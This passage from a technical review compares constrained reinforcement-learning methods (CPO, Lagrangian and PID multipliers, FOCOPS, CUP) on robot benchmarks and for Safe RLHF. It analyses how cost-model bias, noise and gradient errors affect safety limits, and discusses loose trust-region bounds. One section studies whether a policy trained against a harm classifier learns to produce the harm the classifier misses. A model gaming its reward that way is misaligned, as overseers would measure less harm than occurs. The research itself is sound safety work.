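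In the invented example from earlier, the limit is 10, pursuing reward adds 4 to the cost at each update, and each unit of multiplier subtracts 2. If CPO wrongly estimates from its samples that pursuing reward adds only 3, then at a cost of 12 it sets the multiplier to 2.5 to bring the cost to 10, but the cost falls only to 11. At the next update it sets the multiplier to 2, again to reach 10, and the cost stays at 11. The cost will remain there as long as CPO's estimate is off by the same amount.

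A Lagrangian method can't settle at a cost of 11 when the limit is 10, because the multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above the limit. The multiplier may overshoot and oscillate, but the method doesn't require an estimate of how strongly the multiplier affects the cost. This advantage covers only errors in predicting how the cost will change, not errors in measuring it.

### PID control of the multiplier

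In 2020 Stooke and colleagues, among them Achiam, kept the running total but made the multiplier react faster. Their remedy, described earlier, is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that make up the multiplier:

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\textstyle\sum e+K_D\max(0,\,e-e_{\text{previous}})\Big).$$

Here $e$ is the current excess over the limit, and developers choose the three weights $K$. The middle term is the ordinary running total, and the last term applies only when the cost is rising.

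If all three weights are 0.5 and the excess rises from 1 to 2, the running total contributes 1.5, the present excess 1 and the rise 0.5, so the multiplier is 3. If the excess instead falls from 2 to 1, the running total still contributes 1.5, but the present excess adds only 0.5, so the multiplier is 2. The ordinary rule would give 1.5 whether the excess was rising or falling.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed FOCOPS, say the controller damps oscillations and reduces violations. It also takes no more computation than an ordinary multiplier, since it uses only measured costs. So by 2020, developers could get much of CPO's quick response to a violation without using the Fisher matrix. Dai and colleagues did not use the controller in Safe RLHF either.

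### FOCOPS and CUP

The FOCOPS and CUP papers compare their methods with CPO and Lagrangian methods on simulated robots with a speed limit. In the FOCOPS paper, Zhang and colleagues set each limit at half the speed that an unconstrained PPO policy reached. They wrote their own version of CPO based on Achiam's public code and adapted public code for the Lagrangian methods. For FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods, they tried six different caps on the multiplier and kept the best. They did no comparable search for CPO, which has no such cap.

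Yang and colleagues used almost the same limits in the CUP paper. Each cell below gives the average return and then the average cost over 10 seeds.

| Robot and limit | Experiments | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | FOCOPS paper | 1,406 / 100 | 1,586 / 108 | 1,291 / 99 | 1,830 / 103 | – |
| Ant, 103 | CUP paper | 1,030 / 121 | 481 / 131 | 1,012 / 112 | 1,663 / 101 | 1,744 / 99 |
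| Hopper, 83 | FOCOPS paper | 1,167 / 80 | 750 / 88 | 1,434 / 81 | 1,953 / 82 | – |
| Hopper, 83 | CUP paper | 876 / 77 | 1,025 / 40 | 1,010 / 83 | 1,688 / 102 | 2,026 / 80 |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | FOCOPS paper | 20 / 23.9 | 21 / 28.6 | 30 / 24.7 | 32 / 25.3 | – |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | CUP paper | 19 / 42.1 | 27 / 49.6 | 36 / 54.9 | 28 / 26.5 | 33 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid, 20 | FOCOPS paper | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 471 / 18.9 | 4,530 / 18.6 | – |
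| Humanoid, 20 | CUP paper | 327 / 26.1 | 308 / 18.2 | 322 / 22.9 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |

The two papers report conflicting results for the same algorithms. On the humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 13 times as high in one paper as in the other, and CPO stays within the limit in one but exceeds it in the other. Differences in code, settings or length of training could all be responsible. These differences clearly matter more here than the choice between CPO and a Lagrangian method, so small gaps in such tables mean little. Each group's method also did best overall in its own paper.

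In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CPO ended under the limit on all six speed-limit tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. CPO met the limit even though it used only the latest batch of 2,048 steps, about two full-length episodes, for each update. But speed is an easier cost to control, because it accumulates at every step and changes gradually with the policy. A Safety Gym robot incurs a cost only when it does something unsafe in a layout it has never seen.

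Zhang and colleagues also recreated Circle for the ant and the humanoid with a limit of 50. All the methods ended near or below that limit. CPO's return was 391 with the ant and 671 with the humanoid, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was similar, at 417 and 698. PPO-Lagrangian's was much higher, at 637 and 1,025. In these tasks, replacing TRPO's step with PPO's made far more difference than changing how the multiplier was set. This is a good practical argument for PPO-Lagrangian, but it has little to do with the theory of constraints.

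Ji and Dai knew the CUP results best. In those tests, CUP met the limit on all five tasks, while CPO exceeded it on three and PPO-Lagrangian on four, though only slightly on one. Robot tests can therefore help explain why Safe RLHF doesn't use CPO, but they make the absence of CUP harder to explain. Ji and Dai also helped write OmniSafe, which includes CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain it either.

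### Newer methods

A 2026 comparison ran these methods in one library. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, used OmniSafe for nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. They were testing a method of their own, CSPO, which adds a correction to the usual Lagrange multiplier whenever the policy is over the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\text{excess}}{\|b\|^2}.$$

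As before, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. When a small change in parameters strongly affects the cost, the gradient is large and the correction is small. With an excess of 2 and $\alpha=0.5$, a gradient of length 2 adds 0.25 to the multiplier, and a gradient of length 0.5 adds 4.

CPO's multiplier is $(r+\lambda c)/s$, where $c$ is the excess and $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the trust region. If the identity matrix replaces the Fisher matrix, $s$ becomes $\|b\|^2$, so the term that responds to the excess has the same form as CSPO's correction. CSPO thus combines a running total with a simplified version of CPO's immediate response, and needs only one extra gradient per round of data collection.

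The table gives return and cost for seven of the nine tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
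| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO looks far better on these seven tasks than in Ray and colleagues' 2019 benchmark. It exceeds the limit on four of them, usually by two or three units, and its returns are close to PPO-Lagrangian's on most. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit on three, never by more than 1.8 units, so its advantage is modest and much smaller than in 2019.

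The PID controller did well on the walking robots, but its return collapsed on the four navigation tasks. Its three weights probably did not suit those tasks, which fits the complaint that PID settings seldom carry over between tasks. CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks and did best on navigation, but Belouadah and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for the two kinds of task. On HalfCheetah, one of the two tasks missing from the table, FOCOPS also stayed within the limit and had a higher return than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008).

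Trust-region methods have also found a use where the average cost isn't what matters. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability that an episode's total cost goes over a threshold. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{cost}\ge\ell)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

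The mean cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold $\ell$ to guarantee that the probability of exceeding it is at most 2%, because $1/(1+49)=0.02$. If the threshold is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean cost can be at most 30.

Tangri and Calliess rebuilt three standard tasks and trained every method on them with 30 seeds. Their method, Canary, kept the probability of an episode exceeding the threshold under 2% in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs on the three tasks. CPO, given a cost of 1 for each episode over the threshold, did so in 0%, 0% and 7%. Staying under the limit usually lowered Canary's reward, which was 81 on the ant task, compared with 203 for CPO.

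They also included two methods that limit the average of the worst outcomes, one built on CPO and one on PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The CPO version broke the threshold less often on all three tasks, with probabilities of 3.8%, 1.5% and 2.0%, against 4.8%, 4.5% and 35.4% for the PPO version. The two also estimate costs differently, so the trust region may not explain the whole difference. Still, a trust-region method won this direct comparison, and limiting rare bad outcomes is closer to what Dai and colleagues originally wanted than limiting the average outcome.

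### From robots to language models

Ray and colleagues considered language systems as well as robots. One of their example safety requirements is that a question-answering system should not give false answers about medical emergencies. They also proposed learning cost functions from human data, which Safe RLHF later did. Yang and colleagues, including Ji and Dai, used Safety Gym in their CUP experiments and credited Ray and colleagues with work on the Lagrangian baselines. The Safe RLHF group therefore knew the benchmark, although Dai and colleagues don't cite it as a reason for choosing a Lagrangian method.

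The findings of Ray and colleagues may have influenced the wider field. Belouadah and colleagues write that such findings motivated the move to Lagrangian methods, though some of the methods they list are older than the benchmark.

The results apply only partly to language models. A simulator records exactly when a robot touches a hazard, so these experiments test how well an algorithm limits a correctly measured cost, not one estimated by a learned model.

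Each batch in the robot tests also contains much more information about cost. In Safety Gym, a batch for the point robot has 30 episodes, and each of its 30,000 steps has its own cost, while a batch of 96 language-model responses has only 96 cost scores. The robot policies have two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 100,000 parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model has some 70,000 times as many. If approximation errors made CPO miss its limit in Safety Gym, the problem is likely to be worse with a language model. Noisier cost measurements would also affect a Lagrange multiplier, but updating it doesn't require predicting the effect of each policy update.

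Starting conditions also differ. The ant's cost spiked because it suddenly learned to run, whereas a language model can already write fluently, and often harmfully, when safety fine-tuning begins. Abrupt new skills are probably rarer in fine-tuning, so a slow multiplier is less dangerous. A model with little safety training, like Alpaca-7B, may start well over the cost limit, where CPO's guarantee doesn't apply and CPO has to begin with recovery steps.

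## What measurements of learned cost models show

Perhaps researchers prefer Lagrange multipliers because a learned cost model's scores are too unreliable to justify enforcing the constraint precisely at every update. Whether that explanation works depends on the kind of error. Sampling noise can make a batch's average cost unusually high or low. The estimated cost gradient can point in the wrong direction, so that a step meant to leave harm unchanged increases it. The cost model can also be biased, so that its average score differs from the true level of harm however many responses it scores.

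### The accuracy of Safe RLHF's cost models

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds and tested it on labeled responses. They also trained a unified model on data from all three rounds and used this model only for evaluation.

| Cost model | More harmful response ranked higher | Safe or unsafe classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
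| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

Disagreement among the annotators limits how high the ranking figures can go. Annotators agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. If that figure refers to rankings and the annotators' errors are independent, each annotator picks the consensus answer about 79% of the time, since $0.79^2+0.21^2\approx0.67$. A cost model that always predicted the consensus would then match a single annotator's choice only about 79% of the time, so 74% to 76% is near the maximum.

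Classification accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round. Dai and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the later responses came from models that had already had safety training, and some of the prompts were deliberate attacks, so there were probably fewer obvious harms and more borderline cases. Because each round used a new cost model, these figures don't show how one cost model's accuracy changes while a policy trains against it.

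An accuracy of 85% also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly missed harm or false alarms. Missed harm makes the average cost too low, while false alarms make it too high. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong upward bias in Safe RLHF's cost model, which passed only 94 of 1,000 responses as safe, although human reviewers had confirmed that at least 714 were safe.

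### Recent harm classifiers

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the direction of errors for 13 models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. The last two columns of the table apply the measured error rates to two policies, one with half of its responses harmful and one with a tenth.

| Model | False alarms | Missed harm | Flagged if 50% are harmful | Flagged if 10% are harmful |
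|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 89% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 45% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 28% | 13% |

OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful responses. When the true rate of harmful responses is 10%, its estimate is still only about 3 percentage points too high, because its false alarms outnumber the harmful responses it misses. The average alone therefore does not show how many harmful responses it misses.

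The table also shows that bias changes as the policy becomes safer. GPT-5.4-mini understates harm by 5 points when half the responses are harmful and overstates it by 7 points when a tenth are. A correction measured at the start of training could therefore have the wrong sign by the end.

Four dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful content. Hu attributes part of this to content outside the categories they were built for. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of style raised the share of harm that safety judges missed by up to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning changes a model's style, so a cost model's error rate could rise during training even if the content stayed the same.

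Hu also measured calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the responses it gives an 80% probability of harm, about 80% are harmful. All six general-purpose models in the main test were overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by one fitted number, its temperature, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A temperature of 3, for example, lowers a probability of 99.8% to 89%.

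This correction never moves a probability across 50%, so it leaves every decision unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B would still flag 85% of harmless items. A classifier can also be accurate without being well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers tested, but their confidence was less reliable.

### Accuracy while a policy trains against the classifier

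These tests use fixed collections of text. Training keeps changing a policy's responses in whatever way improves its score, so the policy might learn to produce the kinds of harm the classifier misses. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* with Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes.

Before any training, Jev assigned a probability of at least 93% of being safe to 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%). It never assigned a probability of harm that high to a harmless response. Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using one minus Jev's probability of harm as the reward on harmful prompts. They used a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the reference for which responses were harmful.

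In the main Llama run, harmful responses that Jev confidently missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. The rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. But missed harm usually became a larger share of the remaining harm, because training reduced detected harm faster than missed harm.

Bias is the difference between the measured level of harm and the true one, so for a cost limit, the amount of harm missed matters more than the share of harm missed. Jev's confident misses would have made the measured rate too low by about 1.5 points early in the main run and about half a point later. Training against Jev therefore reduced this part of the bias.

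The result depends on the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to 0 or 1, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two Llama runs. When they used WildGuard's probability instead of Jev's, missed harm stayed flat when measured with Qwen3Guard, but rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs when measured with a second reference model. Safe RLHF's cost is a graded score, so it is more like the unrounded probability than the rounded one, but a different kind of model produces it.

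Human judgments make all of these numbers less certain. Two people labeled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs. Only 13.3% of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed received a final human label of "harmful". The two annotators also agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one of the ten confidently passed responses whose final human label was "harmful". Some of the "missed harm" may therefore be in responses that people disagree about, and no training method can enforce a limit on harm more precisely than people can define it.

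### Sampling noise in the average cost

Noise is the easiest error to quantify. Liu and colleagues, who developed C-DPO, found costs with a standard deviation of about 16.7. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 16 prompts on every GPU, which makes 256 responses per batch if they used eight GPUs. With that standard deviation, the batch average would typically be off by $16.7/\sqrt{256}$, or about 1, which is a third of the safety margin of 3 that Dai and colleagues set in later rounds.

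CPO uses the batch's average cost to decide whether a step is feasible. If the batch understates the cost by 1, a policy exactly at the limit appears to have one unit to spare, and CPO takes a step that uses it up. The next batch will probably reveal the violation, but its average will also be off, so the true cost keeps fluctuating around the limit by about one unit.

In Safe RLHF, the same error barely changes the policy's objective. With a multiplier of 1 and the learning rate of 0.04 from the later rounds, an error of 1 changes the multiplier by about 4%. Independent errors also partly cancel. Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier, and over 25 updates, independent errors of this size would typically move that logarithm by about 0.2, compared with 1 if they all had the same sign.

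Safe RLHF also smooths the measured cost with a moving average. Averaging the last ten batches equally, for example, would cut the noise from 1 to about 0.3. But the average batch would be 4.5 updates old, so if the cost were rising by 0.2 per update, the moving average would be 0.9 too low, an error almost as large as the original noise.

CPO could use a moving average too, since its formula needs only a number for the current excess. It would then react late, like a Lagrange multiplier, and lose much of its advantage. Larger batches would reduce noise without adding delay, but halving the noise takes four times as many responses.

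If only the finished model matters, a better remedy is to test it on many responses after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) does this with a Lagrangian method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method keeps the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation under the limit. After training, it measures the average cost on held-out prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and releases the model only if the total is still under the limit.

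With 4,000 held-out responses, a spread of 16.7 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the allowance would be only about 0.34. Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though each method had only one run per limit. Still, the procedure shows that a team can account for noise in the final average without enforcing the limit at every update.

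### Error in the cost gradient

The average cost is a single number to estimate from a batch, while the cost gradient has one component to estimate for every trainable parameter. The earlier two-parameter example shows how an error in the cost gradient affects each method. In that example, the reward gradient is (1, 1), the true cost gradient is (1, 0), and the policy is exactly at its cost limit.

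The table compares CPO with a Lagrangian method when the estimated cost gradient is off by 30 degrees. The Lagrangian method takes a step of the same length as CPO and already has the correct multiplier of 1.

| Estimated cost gradient | CPO's multiplier | CPO's step | Change in true cost | Lagrangian step | Change in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), correct | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
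| (0.87, −0.5) | 0.37 | (0.5, 0.87) | +0.5 | (0.09, 1.00) | +0.09 |
| (0.87, 0.5) | 1.37 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | (0.26, 0.97) | +0.26 |

In the second row, CPO predicts no change in cost, but the true cost rises by 0.5. The step also raises the reward by 1.37 instead of 1, so it looks like an especially good update. CPO's line search uses the same batch, so it can easily repeat the error.

The wrong gradient changes both the direction in which CPO reduces the cost and the multiplier, which CPO calculates from the gradient. The Lagrangian method calculates its multiplier from past costs, so only the direction is wrong. Its steps vary much less, but in this example both errors raise the cost, and the method relies on a later increase in the multiplier to bring it back down.

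If the error in the second row persisted, CPO would leave the cost 0.5 over the limit, as in the earlier example of a constant prediction error. A Lagrange multiplier of about 1.15 would hold the cost steady despite the wrong gradient. But if the cost model mistakes a kind of harm for safe text, both the gradient and the average cost are wrong, and the multiplier does not adjust for that harm.

Safe RLHF's ranking accuracy doesn't measure how large such gradient errors were. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy counts every wrong comparison equally, although some errors don't harm training and others help it. It cites earlier studies in which a reward model's ranking accuracy often predicted the trained model's performance poorly. The paper's own measure, which weights errors by how much they harm training, usually predicted performance better, but the correlation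 was sometimes still weak.

### Bias and "Safety as a Budget"

Sampling more responses reduces noise in the average cost score but doesn't correct bias in the cost model. For example, HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues, guarantees a limit on the cost model's average score, not on harm as people would judge it. It also omits the two loss terms that Dai and colleagues used to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. A limit of zero on its scores therefore has no fixed meaning, even when the model meets that limit with high confidence.

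*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) examines how bias affects a Lagrange multiplier. Han trains a model that reads images and text, with a 10% limit on how often it assists with harmful requests and another 10% limit on how often it refuses harmless ones. Each limit has its own multiplier. An existing model, the scorer, estimates the probability that a response is harmful or is a refusal.

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the scorer has to rank them correctly. The multiplier depends on the average score, so that average also has to equal the true rate. A scorer can rank responses correctly and still get the average wrong. For example, squaring every probability preserves the ranking but lowers the average.

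Write $d$ for the limit, $h$ for the true rate of harm or refusal, and $B$ for the bias, so that the measured rate is $h+B$. Han's Proposition 1 describes where the multiplier can come to rest, ignoring noise:

- **It settles between zero and its cap.** The measured rate then equals the limit, so $h=d-B$.
- **It switches off at zero.** The measured rate is at or below the limit, so $h\le d-B$.
- **It saturates at its cap.** The measured rate is at or above the limit, so $h\ge d-B$.

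The proof depends only on the fact that a multiplier between zero and its cap keeps changing until the measured rate equals the limit. With a limit of 10%, such a multiplier stops changing only when the measured rate is 10%.

| Bias | True rate that appears to be 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Training settles at the intended rate |
| +3 points | 7% | The limit is stricter than intended |
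| −3 points | 13% | The limit is looser than intended |
| +16 points | −6%, which is impossible | The multiplier rises to its cap |
| −12 points, with a true rate of 20% | 22% | The multiplier stays at zero |

The bias of +16 points comes from Han's main scorer, an open model with 4 billion parameters and no training for this task. On harmless requests, it estimated the probability that a response was a refusal at 0.18 on average, although only 2% of the responses were refusals. This overestimate raised the multiplier for refusals to between 1.5 and 3.0, which pushed the policy away from refusing while the other multiplier pushed it away from harm.

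To correct the bias, Han had another language model label responses from an unconstrained training run, then fitted a map from raw scores to calibrated probabilities. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly 0.01. Han applied the map to the penalties and to the averages that set the multipliers, but kept the raw scores in the basic reward. The map gives many raw scores the same value, which would hide differences that GRPO uses to compare responses.

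GRPO needed a second change because it normally divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which cancels the multiplier's effect. Han either omitted the division or used Constrained GRPO, a 2026 method that standardizes each score before weighting it. The table gives the share of harmful responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Limits | Scores standardized separately | No division by spread |
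|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| With raw scores | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| With calibrated scores | 4.8% | 6.1% |

With separately standardized scores, calibration lowered harm in every run. Refusals of 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% without limits to 4.0%. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks that Han did not use in training, harm fell from 28.9% without limits to 23.6% with raw scores and 12.8% with calibrated ones.

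Han tested the proposition by distorting Jev's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 turns 0.2 into about 0.62, and with these inflated scores both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Cubing each probability turns 0.2 into 0.008, and with these lower scores the multipliers went to zero and 12.2% of responses were harmful, no better than the 11.0% without limits. These tests are convincing evidence that the average score alone can determine whether a limit works.

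The measurements are weaker evidence of the exact rate of harmful responses at which training settles. In one calibrated run, only 3.2% of training responses were harmful over the last 20 steps, far below the 10% limit, and the multiplier had not yet fallen to zero. The run had probably overshot, so some of its safety may have come from excess pressure rather than an accurate limit.

Correcting only the refusal bias was not enough. Without the refusal limit or division by the spread, raw scores still gave 9.1% harm, compared with 6.1% after full calibration. The harm scores were also biased, by −0.24 early in the run but only −0.02 on average over the whole run. A single average would have hidden the early bias, so Han fitted the map to responses from an entire run.

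The study is small. The policy had 2 billion parameters, and training updated only LoRA adapters, for 80 steps, with three random seeds in the main comparisons. The same language model supplied the calibration labels and judged the final results, which could favor the calibrated version. Two checks reduce this concern. Labels from a different model gave a similar result (6.6% instead of 6.1%), and a human annotator who labeled 200 responses mostly agreed with the judge (kappa 0.85). Han did not test CPO or any other trust-region constrained method.

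Safe RLHF's scores are not probabilities, so Han's formula doesn't directly give a harm rate for them. The logistic function would convert them to probabilities, since Dai and colleagues trained the cost model to predict the safety label through that function. The limit would then have to apply to the average converted score, because a limit on the average raw score doesn't correspond to any particular harm rate.

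### Whether bias affects CPO equally

One objection is that bias can't explain a preference for multipliers, because CPO relies on the same cost model. If the cost model understates the harm rate by 3 percentage points, CPO will hold the true rate precisely at 13% instead of 10%, and a Lagrangian method that converges will end there too. If the bias is negative enough to drive a multiplier to zero, CPO's constraint also stops having any effect.

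The objection is largely right, except when the cost model overstates harm so much that no policy appears to meet the limit. CPO then has to use its recovery step, which ignores reward, possibly at every update. A Lagrangian method with its multiplier capped at 10 still gives reward one eleventh of the total weight. Without a cap, the multiplier would keep rising and reward would gradually lose its influence under the Lagrangian method too.

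Even when bias affects both methods equally, it makes CPO's extra precision less valuable. Suppose that a Lagrangian method typically misses the measured limit by 2 points and CPO by 0.5. If the cost model's bias is typically 5 points and independent of those misses, the combined errors are

$$\sqrt{5^2+2^2}\approx5.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{5^2+0.5^2}\approx5.0.$$

CPO reduces the total error by only about 7%. With a bias of 0.5 points, it would reduce the total by two thirds, from about 2.1 to 0.7. A team with a badly biased cost model should therefore improve its labels and calibration first. The case for CPO is then stronger, as long as the limit matters during training and the gradients are good enough.

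Cost-model error explains part of the preference for multipliers. Noise and gradient errors harm CPO more than they harm Lagrangian methods, especially with small batches, which is a sound technical reason to choose a Lagrange multiplier. Bias only makes CPO's precision less worthwhile. Cost-model error is weaker as a historical explanation, because Dai and colleagues don't give it as a reason for using a multiplier. It also can't explain why they didn't use FOCOPS or CUP, which in practice also use slowly changing multipliers.

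## Whether a guarantee for each update carries over to text generation

CPO's per-update guarantee was too loose to rule anything out in the robot tasks, and for text its bound isn't finite. The formula for how far an update may exceed the constraint limit has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator. In language-model training, the score arrives once, after the last token, and shouldn't count for less because the response was long, so $\gamma$ is normally set to 1 and the denominator becomes zero.

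Responses do end, though, which allows a different kind of bound. Qi and colleagues derive two such bounds for responses of up to $T$ tokens. They state both for reward, but replacing reward with minus cost turns each into an upper bound on the new policy's cost.

### Bounds for responses of limited length

The bound closest to CPO's is

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;J_C(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\Big[C(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big]+2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

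$y$ is a response from the current policy $\pi_k$, $C(y)$ is its cost, and $\rho_t$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the new policy divided by the probability under $\pi_k$. The expectation is the surrogate, and the last term bounds its error. $\xi$ is the largest absolute cost of any response, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest TV distance between the two policies' next-token distributions after any partial response.

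Suppose a two-token response has a cost of 1 if both tokens are bad and 0 otherwise, and the old policy picks a bad token 10% of the time at each position. If the new policy doubles both probabilities, the average cost rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the surrogate predicts 0.03. These are the same numbers as in the example of the robot near the edge.

A response of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs of tokens, and each pair can add as much as $4\xi D_{\max}^2$ to the error. With costs between −10 and 10, the error term comes to about 5.2 million times $D_{\max}^2$. To keep it under 0.1, the distance $D_{\max}$ has to stay below about 0.00014, so an update can move no more than about 0.014% of the probability at any token.

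If every token's probability moved by 10%, the limit of Safe RLHF's clip range, the distance would be 0.05 and the error term about 13,000, even though the assumed costs range only from −10 to 10. That range is generous, given the spread of 16.7 in C-DPO's tests. If the largest cost were 50, the permitted distance would shrink to 0.00006.

Qi and colleagues' other bound replaces the error term with $4\xi$ times the sum of the average distances at all positions. It grows only linearly with the size of the change, and they recommend it for larger updates and longer responses. If the change is spread evenly over 512 tokens, however, this bound is smaller than the quadratic one only above a distance of about 0.004 per token, where both already permit an error of 80. It helps when an update changes few tokens. With a distance of 0.05 at five positions and zero elsewhere, it gives 10, while the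 quadratic bound gives 13,000.

### Tighter bounds for long responses

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the error bound's growth with response length $T$ from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, and to $T$ in some cases. For responses of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token, the classical bound is 1,677 and the $T^{3/2}$ bound is 35. The linear bound is 8.2 if the KL divergence of the whole response is only 0.01. If the TV distance is also smaller than the KL divergence implies, the classical bound is 839 and the best new bound is 4.1.

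These are roughly 200-fold improvements, but an error of 4.1 is still more than four times the largest possible reward. The guarantees are therefore vacuous at these settings, although Li and colleagues call them non-vacuous. For 512 tokens and costs between −10 and 10, the $T^{3/2}$ bound would permit a distance of about 0.0004 per token, which is three times as much as before but still tiny.

All of these bounds need a cap on the KL divergence after every partial response the model could produce, including those that no batch contains. Li and colleagues prove that a small average can't replace this cap. If the divergence is 1 after one partial response and 0 after all others, the average approaches 0 as that partial response becomes rarer, but the maximum stays at 1.

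Their method discards every sampled response in which any token exceeds the cap. They acknowledge that this doesn't supply the missing condition. The bound applies only if all reachable contexts satisfy the cap, and in that case the method discards nothing. They also give a bound that doesn't need this condition, but it adds the share of discarded responses to the permitted error, so discarding 30% would add 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

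Another approach sets stricter limits on changes to early tokens, because those changes affect more of what follows. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error bound weights each token's change in proportion to the number of tokens after it. In a 512-token response, the first token has a weight of 511 and the 502nd a weight of 10. Their method also caps the average distance over every prefix of the response.

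If the cap on the average is a tenth of the cap on single tokens, the error bound is a tenth as large. In the 512-token example, single tokens could then move by about 0.0004, but the average would have to stay near 0.00004. Mao and colleagues' bound still grows with the square of the length.

### A whole response as one action

The pairs of tokens cause a problem only because these bounds treat every token as a separate action. RLHF can instead be described with the entire response as one action, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the bandit view. The model sees a prompt, writes a response, and receives one score. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that this simplification loses nothing, because adding a token changes the text in a completely predictable way and the reward model scores only finished responses.

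Under this description CPO's error term disappears. That is an inference from CPO's definitions, not a result in the CPO paper. Write $w$ for the new policy's probability of a whole response divided by the old policy's:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t.$$

For a given prompt $x$, the new policy's average cost is the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)\,C(x,y)$ over all responses, which equals the sum of $\pi_k(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\,C(x,y)$. Averaging over prompts gives

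$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_k}\big[w(x,y)\,C(x,y)\big].$$

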